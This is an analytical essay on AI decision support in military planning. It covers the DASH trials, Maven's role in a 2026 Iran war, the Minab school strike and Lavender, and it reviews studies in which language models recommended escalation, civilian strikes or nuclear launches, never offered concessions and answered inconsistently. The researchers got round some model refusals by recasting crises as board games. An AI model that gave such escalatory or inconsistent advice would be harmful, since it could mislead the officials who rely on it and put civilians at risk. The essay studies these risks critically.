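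British agencies seem to have said little in public about which of these recommendations they adopted. CETaS returned to the subject in 2025 with its joint report on strategic warning. *Yes, No, Maybe So*, published the same year by researchers at an American national laboratory, addresses the related problem of how to show analysts a model's uncertainty so that they trust the model to the right degree.

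CETaS left open when an assessment should mention AI, since a label on every translated document would soon mean nothing. A reasonable test is whether the judgement would change without the machine's contribution. In the blockade, the analyst might write: "We judge it likely that the navy will fire on a merchant ship within two weeks. Without the forecasting model, we would call the chances roughly even. Nobody has tested the model on this navy." The prime minister would then know how much the model had affected the warning, and could ask the analyst why they had relied on it that much.

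## Speed and military planning

An analyst needs time to explain why he relied on a forecasting model, and many officers think modern war won't allow it. During the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said AI helped his leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. The argument for giving machines more authority on these grounds has three premises:

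1. The side that decides faster wins.
2. Machines plan faster than people.
3. Once machines do the planning, human review is what holds decisions up.

The three premises, even if true, don't quite show that armed forces should reduce human review, because a force can also relieve a bottleneck by adding reviewers or starting earlier. Review also catches mistakes, which may do more harm than the delay. How much this matters depends on the level of the decision.

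### From missile defence to the Cuban crisis

The argument is strongest for missile defence. A rocket from Gaza can reach the Israeli town of Sderot in about 15 seconds, so a defender who takes 20 seconds to decide is too late. When hundreds of drones and missiles arrive within a few hours, no human team can decide in real time which to intercept and with what, as the analyst Aaron McLean says in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. All three premises and most of the conclusion hold here. Officers can settle the important judgements beforehand, such as giving a hospital priority over a warehouse, and a mistaken launch usually wastes only an interceptor.

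Mistaken launches can also kill friendly forces. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Speed can't correct a wrong identification or stop a weapon that nobody has detected. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Army investigators found that American and allied forces intercepted most of the incoming strikes but didn't detect this drone, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Witnesses said the buildings weren't fortified against drones. The military could have fortified them at an ordinary pace before the war.

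The argument for speed is weakest in a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. On 16 October President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building missile sites on the island, and most of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. After several days of debate he chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, room to retreat, and they reached a settlement by 28 October. Kennedy said that December that he probably wouldn't have chosen as prudently if he had needed to act in the first 24 hours. American officials also didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they could have used against an invasion after an air strike.

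Acting first in that crisis could have led to a war that both sides lost, so the first premise fails. The second is true but hardly matters, because Kennedy wasn't short of strike plans. He needed to work out what Khrushchev would accept. As for the third, the days of review led to the better decision. Delay did have a price, since Soviet crews were making more missiles ready to fire, but Kennedy could afford days. Faster machines would have helped him most at the beginning. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and analysts identified the missiles the next day. Software that did this within an hour might have given Kennedy an extra day to think. (A warning of nuclear attack, which may leave a president only minutes, is a separate problem.)

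Operational decisions fall between these cases, and the third premise often fails for them because forces take so long to move. Suppose a staff plans an air strike in 19 minutes, a commander reviews the plan for 5, and the aircraft need two hours to arrive. The bombs land after 144 minutes. Software that plans in one minute cuts this to 126. Removing the review as well cuts it to 121, a further saving of only 4 per cent. The premise is stronger if the target is a mobile missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes and an armed drone is already overhead.

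### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested the second premise in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, DASH-2, people and software planned strikes on a set of targets using the aircraft and weapons available. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds, although not all of the software's plans would have worked. Air University, the Air Force's education centre, reports that the software was about as accurate as the people, and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to read one company's output, so software would have to select which plans people saw.

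DASH-3 took place in Las Vegas in the autumn of 2025. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, describes seven teams of developers, six from companies and one from the Air Force, working with American, Canadian and British military operators. Some problems were routine, such as planning an air strike or finding new bases for aircraft whose own base was damaged. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports stranger ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's aims to spreadsheets of missile performance.

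| | Time to produce courses of action | Share "viable and tactically valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI tool | Under 1 minute | 97% |
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |

According to War on the Rocks, an American military commentary site, "viable and tactically valid" essentially means that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. It doesn't mean that the plan would beat an enemy who responds to it, or that it was the best plan available.

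The comparison also favours the software. It compares the best tool with people in general, and the official account doesn't give the other tools' scores. The company behind the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The one-minute figure leaves out the time people spent on that work. The trial was a two-week sprint, and organisers had to add the effects of weather by hand.

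Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the human participants outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. Still, a real war would bring unfamiliar problems and stress too, and software that retains every line of a briefing has an advantage.

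DASH-3 is therefore good evidence that software can quickly draft feasible plans from well-prepared data, but not that a headquarters could do without its planners. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. A participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions", which someone still has to complete.

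### Thunderforge and Agent Network

The Pentagon has commissioned larger planning systems, but the public evidence for them is mostly promises. In March 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit announced a contract with Scale AI for Thunderforge, a system for planning campaigns across a whole region, with Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril as partners. The first users were to be the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Scale AI said its software agents would help planners combine information, generate several courses of action and test them in simulated wargames. Neither Scale AI nor the Pentagon seems to have published a comparison of Thunderforge's plans with those of a human staff.

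War on the Rocks says that the newer Agent Network, launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. The Pentagon had told a group of priority projects, including Agent Network, to give initial demonstrations by July. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed that deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status. So it is unclear how well Agent Network works, and its speed does not show whether the options it produces are good.

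### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Admiral Cooper described as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later gave a total of "13,000 targets in 38 days" (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*), or about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry write of 13,000 strikes, which may be a different count because one target can be struck several times.

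Planners relied heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war with Iran. It combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user can also pick a weapon or aircraft for a target, order the strike and watch the result. Maven began as a Pentagon project of about 45 people who used software to find suspects in drone video, and all the American combatant commands now use it.

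The role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, inside Maven is less clear. Kane and Chaudhry say that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the software generated hundreds of coordinates while American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, so some accounts may have confused the two numbers. A source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting. At the time, the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's use.

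In June the government filed a sworn statement from Stanley that connected a rival model, a version of xAI's Grok, with Maven and the strikes on Iran, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. The government was opposing an environmental lawsuit over gas turbines that power an xAI site, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

Suppose, though, that Maven did nominate 1,000 targets in 24 hours and that people reviewed them all that day. One reviewer working without a break would have about 86 seconds per target, and twenty working in parallel would have about 29 minutes per target. The actual times could be very different. Public accounts of the campaign don't give the number of reviewers, which is needed to work out how much checking took place, and staff may also have checked many of the targets in the weeks before the war.

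Slow review can be easy to fix. If each target needs 30 minutes of review, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or 63 people working eight hours each. A country that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably find 63 more analysts, although training them takes longer than buying software. It could also strike 500 targets on the first day and the rest on the second.

Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers and targeting at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that it would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out the strikes in that way without AI. He is probably right about the pace, although American forces reached about half that pace in 2003 without language models. But the attackers set the pace themselves, because they chose when to start. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American forces were still bombing five weeks later. The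 war also showed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The campaign is strong evidence that AI can speed up strikes, but much weaker evidence that speed wins wars.

### The school at Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault and that the military had then opened a formal investigation. In October, officials planned to withhold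 the report until after the November elections at the earliest, so most of what the public knows about the findings comes from unnamed officials.

The school in Minab, Iran, was reportedly on a target list because the site had once been part of a military compound and American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Satellite images showed that the school had a playground and that walls and separate entrances now divided it from the base. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before language models. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because military databases had its location wrong. In March 2026, the sources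 for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people rather than AI.

AI's contribution is harder to establish. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also said the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

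CNN's sources described a different failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* quotes them as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern different programs or different people, because staff who ignored warnings can't also have been reassured by the lack of one.

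Nobody has shown that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg found that Maven had recommended the site, but a recommendation could simply have repeated the faulty database entry. In March, CBS News couldn't verify whether Claude had played any part in the strike.

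On either account, the school needed more review than it got. Somebody had to compare the database entry with a recent photograph, and software could have helped. After the attack, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This is a good use of fast software because it can check all 1,000 targets without delaying most of them, but officers then need time to investigate the ones it flags.

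The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, brought the wider question to Congress on 16 September 2026 with its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The strike on a school in Minab supports them, since people had the final say over targets in that campaign. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so nobody who runs these systems was there to answer the criticism.

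A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with a related complaint. They were concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

### Israeli and Chinese systems

Israel's use of such systems in Gaza shows what can happen to review when software produces targets faster than people can check them. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli army chief of staff, said in 2023 that his intelligence officers used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. One Israeli system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to strike. Another, Lavender, rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

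In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli army AI system, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for a list of 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify each target independently.

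The testimony is anonymous and the army disputes it. If it is accurate, the officers formally had authority over each strike but had almost none in practice. Twenty seconds is enough time to notice that a target is a woman, but not to find out that a man only shares a militant's name.

The evidence on China is about what its army wants and what its researchers claim. According to War on the Rocks, procurement documents describe AI decision-support systems partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. Chinese military writers have complained for years that some commanders can't judge a situation, make operational decisions or deal with surprises. In October 2025, Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours.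 They may well be right about the speed, but speed doesn't show that the assessments were sound.

Kochavi praised his machine for its output, whereas the Chinese documents express hope that AI will help weak commanders make better decisions. The Chinese aim seems riskier for operational planning, because officers who can't judge a situation are also poorly placed to notice when software has misjudged it. War on the Rocks points out that an enemy could exploit officers' deference to software with decoy formations and false signals, without breaking into the software. This weakens the common argument that the United States must cut review because China will, since Chinese headquarters that act quickly on false information may help their enemy.

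### What to do with the time saved

More careful defenders of automation accept that people need time to review decisions and propose to save that time on other tasks. Much staff work is collecting data and assembling briefings, which takes many hours but little judgement. Henley reports that Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH-3, hoped AI would "free up" time for "the human aspects of warfare". War on the Rocks proposes that headquarters shrink the part that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it.

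The invented blockade shows how faster planning could help. The ally has eleven days of gas left and a convoy takes four days to arrive, so the prime minister has seven days to decide. If her staff take three days to draft the options, she has four left to consider them. If software and a smaller staff draft them overnight, she has six. She could use the extra two days to telephone the blockading government or ask a sceptical admiral to look for flaws in the convoy plan.

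However, commanders can also spend the time they save on more targets, which seems to have happened in Iran. Officers also learn less when planning is automated, because they find a plan's weak points by building it. An officer who worked out the refuelling for a convoy knows which tanker it can't do without, while one who receives the finished plan may have to discover this under pressure. Staffs that stop planning by hand may also be unable to plan when the network fails. The ally could limit these problems by having officers draft one of the three options themselves. It should also decide how many days to reserve for review before it buys the software, so that faster drafting makes the cabinet's first meeting earlier without changing the sailing date.

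## What language models advise in simulated crises

Suppose the ally's officers draft one of the three options by hand and a language model drafts the other two. The cabinet then needs to know what kind of plan such models tend to favour. Past crises are a poor test because the models' training data includes how those crises ended, so researchers invent crises and record what the models recommend. In some of these experiments, models started arms races and fired nuclear weapons, while in others they nearly always chose to negotiate or to match the other side's actions. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the crisis.

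### Two experiments from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base) in charge of invented countries with simplified versions of real countries' histories and aims. Each simulation had eight countries, all run by copies of the same model, and began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy wrote down its private reasoning, sent messages and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ran from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then summarised the consequences.

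All five models escalated to some degree, most of them even when the simulation began in peace. The countries tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reused the game, reports that the original researchers ran each simulation ten times and that no model de-escalated during a simulation. GPT-4-Base escalated most, but it hadn't received the further training that favours answers people rate highly, so its behaviour is a poor guide to that of any product a ministry would buy.

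Having one model play every country may also have made the arms races worse. If a model tends to respond to an arms purchase by buying arms itself, a purchase by one of eight copies will lead the others to buy more. The same model might give moderate advice to a government facing a calmer opponent.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people. They recruited 214 participants with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds and formed 48 teams to advise an American president in a simulated crisis. Near the Taiwan Strait, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small Chinese militia boats. In the second of the game's two moves, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams, running the same game 80 times for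 each set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched the teams on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. They were more aggressive on some actions but not others. All three models were more likely than people to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though these were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation with China, in that order.

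The simulated discussions contained little real disagreement. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change what the players did. A ministry couldn't have used these models to learn how a hawkish cabinet and a cautious one would argue about the same crisis.

### Differences between models

A team at CSIS and the company Scale AI tested seven models with multiple-choice questions, because a multi-day game is slow to run and hard to repeat. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) put different countries into 400 short scenarios written by specialists in international relations. This produced 66,473 questions about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, each with two or three possible responses. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended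 significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less force when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that France also got the more forceful advice.

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which facts in a briefing move a model towards war. He invented five wars and varied seven facts in each, such as the odds of victory and the expected number of deaths, which gave 640 versions. GPT-4o mini read each version 100 times and rated how strongly it favoured sending in troops or aircraft, from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 35. High odds of victory added about 23 points, and strong support at home added about 26. Heavy military losses, economic damage, international condemnation and civilian deaths each lowered the rating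 by roughly 5 to 10 points, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect. Overstating public support in a briefing could therefore change the advice more than understating civilian deaths.

Chupilkin's model leaned most towards war when it led the ally of an island facing invasion (43 points) and least when it led the state planning to invade a self-governing island (30), a difference many people would approve of. He also gave the test to other models, whose averages ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although both had been among the more restrained models in the CSIS benchmark. A ministry that chose a model for its restraint on one test could therefore find it less restrained on another.

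Models also differ in how often they choose civilian targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* reports on 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all of which sometimes did so. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per conflict and Gemini 0.90. The study's measure of harm to civilians rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A defence ministry that selects between such models on price alone is also deciding, perhaps unknowingly, how much harm to civilians its plans will allow.

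### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announced intention. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

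Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95 per cent of the games. This figure does not measure nuclear use. The models reached the level of battlefield nuclear weapons or higher in 64 to 86 per cent of their games, depending on the model. Because threats of strategic strikes rank above battlefield use on Payne's scale, some of those games may have involved only threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen severe but lesser actions.

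GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. It reached the battlefield nuclear level in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and lost them all, but it reached that level in every game with a deadline and won 75 per cent of them. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, if a government has eleven days of gas, a model that gave cautious advice in open-ended tests may give different advice on the tenth day.

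Eight of the 30 actions were concessions of some kind, but the models picked none of them in about 650 choices, even when they were losing. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which an adviser that behaved like these models would never have suggested. However, Payne's games always ended with a winner and a loser, whereas in 1962 both governments could claim to have gained something.

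In August 2026 the CSIS and Scale AI team published a much larger test without a winner, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It used 151 scenarios written by two specialists, varied which country was taking the advice, and sometimes added pressure, such as a statement that the state's survival was at risk. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 resulting questions five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The two nuclear options made up between 8 per cent of answers (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM). Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

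Restraint in a crisis didn't always carry over to the benchmark's other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini declined about 70 per cent of the time. The models agreed almost completely, however, that a country shouldn't build nuclear weapons.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) compares the advice models gave when asked the same question in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, so a launch would win at once without retaliation. The country was losing, level or far ahead, and each model answered 30 times per situation in each language. When the country was far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40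 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it did so in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. Five of the other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

Models weren't always more cautious in other languages than in English. With the country far ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a launch in 53 per cent of English runs, 13 per cent of Japanese runs, and every French and Portuguese run. Touchent also tested the language of the question separately from the language of the model's reasoning. Given the question in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when it had to reason in English and 37 per cent when it had to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction about reasoning, the figure was 40 per cent, so telling the model to write out its reasoning in English more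 than doubled the rate.

Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and the model did mention moral harms more often when reasoning in Japanese. Nobody outside the companies can check this explanation against the training data. Whatever the cause, officials in Tokyo and Washington could ask the same model the same question, each in their own language, and get different advice.

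### Experiments with little escalation

Six months before he published his nuclear tournament, Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, reported almost the opposite result. He wanted to know whether models take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as prospect theory says people do. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, faced a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a quarrel over a trade route. They could negotiate for a certain half-point of control over the disputed area or route, match the rival's move for a 50 per cent chance of one point, or escalate for a 25 per cent chance of two points. The three options are worth the same on average:

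1 × 0.5 = 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

The models chose to escalate once in about 720 answers, but they matched the rival's move in 43 per cent. In the border dispute, they matched it 75 per cent of the time when the text described losing territory and only 32 per cent when it described gaining some. When Payne presented the border dispute in French, they escalated 12 times in 245 answers, compared with none in English.

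The models behaved very differently in a football-like scenario with the same odds. When their team was losing, they took the gamble equivalent to escalation 86 per cent of the time. Payne thinks that words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy" lead models to imitate a responsible statesman, while a team losing in the last two minutes calls for a bold play. When he reduced the scenario to its mathematics, the two models he tested rated the options equally good every time.

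Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation deliberately. They ran the game devised by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral 7B, beginning each simulation in peace. One change was to lower the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives a 60 per cent chance to waiting, 30 per cent to threatening and 10 per cent to striking. At 0.5, the program squares these numbers and rescales them, which gives about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. (Real models apply this to fragments of text, so the effect on whole decisions is less tidy.)

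The game scores each action from −2 for steps such as peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear attack. Lowering the model's temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, to 2.76. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent. The countries took about six nuclear actions across the ten simulations at the original settings, and none when the model was asked to consider de-escalation.

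Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They show that a sentence or two can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but their evidence comes from one small model, one scenario and ten runs of each version. They also acknowledge that the game doesn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a government that let its neighbour take a province without protest would get an excellent score. Lowering the temperature is not a general remedy either, because it makes a model's most likely answer more common, even when that answer is to strike.

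### How menus, roles and framing change the advice

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the set-ups without changing the model.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne (2026), no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | Reached that level or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne (2026), deadline | Lead a nuclear power until a fixed last turn | Reached that level or higher in every game |
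| Touchent, in English | Advise on the last move of a game it could win by launching | 100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | Pick one of five responses to a written scenario | Under 2% of answers |

The contrast arises partly because a game contains many decisions and a benchmark question only one, so a model can be cautious in nearly every answer and still escalate in many long games. In the game with eight countries and 14 days, the models take 112 turns. If each turn carried an independent 1 per cent chance of a violent action, about 68 per cent of games would contain at least one. At the rate of one in 720 from Payne's earlier study, about 14 per cent would. After the first violent action, the chances are no longer independent, because the other countries respond to it.

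The role a model is given also affects its advice. Touchent's prompt said that the country's leadership "expects you to WIN", and the rules made launching the surest way to win. A recommendation to launch under those rules partly shows that the model can follow instructions. In Payne's 2025 study, the models could gain modest amounts of territory, and there was no winner. Claude Sonnet 4, which appeared in both of Payne's studies, escalated at most once in the English-language crises of the earlier study but reached the battlefield nuclear level in 86 per cent of its games in the later one.

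A model can recommend only the options it is given, so it helps to compare each result with random choice. Two of the five options in the nuclear benchmark's escalation scenarios were nuclear, so random choice would select a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time, well above the models' 8 to 23 per cent. In Payne's tournament, random choice would have produced a concession more than a quarter of the time, but the models never made one. The mix of options therefore cannot explain the absence of concessions, although the rules of the game may have discouraged them.

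In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues tested their answer options by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions and letting the models write their own proposals. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 arms-control proposals were for conditional cooperation. A model that appeared to reject arms control when it had to answer yes or no may therefore have favoured a tougher agreement. Only one of the 40 proposals across all subjects had a nuclear element.

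Adding two sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect than these changes to the available options and the model's role. The sentences raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. However, an official who frames a crisis as a matter of national survival would probably write more than two sentences about it, so these results may understate the effect in practice.

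### What invented crises leave out

People and models might both act more boldly in a simulation because nobody dies. Governments still learn from wargames with human players, who also know the crisis isn't real. But some language models won't answer at all. Touchent presented his crisis as a board game because several models refused to say directly whether a country should launch a nuclear strike. Payne left one version of Gemini out of his 2025 study because it often declined to make the military decisions. These choices let the experiments go ahead, but they hide refusals that an official might encounter in practice.

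The invented countries in the simulations are less detailed than real ones. A minister's question would come with intelligence files, a history of past dealings and a legal adviser's objections, any of which might change the answer. A government system would also have its own instructions and documents, and according to the nuclear benchmark paper, it may behave differently from the model it is built on.

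Developers have since released successors to most of the models in these studies, so the exact percentages are out of date. It is unclear whether the tendencies have weakened. In the game by Lamparth and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was more willing to fire on Chinese vessels than the two later models. But the newer models in Payne's tournament often reached the nuclear level. Payne used a different game, so his results don't show whether older models would have done better or worse.

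The main difficulty in judging these studies is that their scenarios have no agreed correct answers. Escalation can be right, for instance when a threat stops an invasion that restraint would have invited. Comparing models with experts would at least show whether the models' advice is unusual, but among these studies only Lamparth and colleagues did so, and their participants leaned towards an American point of view. Payne calls his models' use of nuclear weapons high by historical standards. However, his game had to produce a winner by turn 15, a requirement real leaders never faced, so it would be fairer to compare the models with people playing the same game. If human players also fired nuclear weapons in most games, that would suggest the rules explain the result more than the models do.

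### Escalation, inconsistency and bias by country

These experiments have found that models sometimes favour force, that they change their answers when somebody repeats the question, and that they give different countries different advice. Reports often merge these findings under the claim that AI is "dangerously escalatory", but a model can have any of these faults without the others, and officials would have to deal with each differently.

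In the experiments, the tendency to favour force varied with the model, the options offered and the presence of a deadline, so officials cannot apply a fixed discount like the one they apply to a general who always wants more troops. They can still ask for options the models leave out. In the blockade, the ally's staff should ask the model specifically for an option that offers the blockading government something it wants, since Payne's models never offered a concession unprompted. They could also add the request to consider de-escalation, but they should tell the prime minister if they do. Otherwise she may take the resulting caution as the model's assessment of the crisis when it partly reflects her own staff's instructions.

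Models often answer the same question differently, so a single answer is weak evidence of what a model would recommend. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs of an escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek had a high rate of nuclear answers, but 78 per cent of them were on questions where its other runs had recommended something milder. An official who asked DeepSeek once might therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat, but get milder advice by asking again.

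Officials can also ask a model the same question repeatedly and report only the answer they prefer. If a model recommends a threat 20 per cent of the time, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and can then show only that answer to the minister. Staff should decide beforehand how many times to ask, and report all the answers. Variation among the answers may show that the model has no firm basis for choosing. Agreement is less informative, since Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

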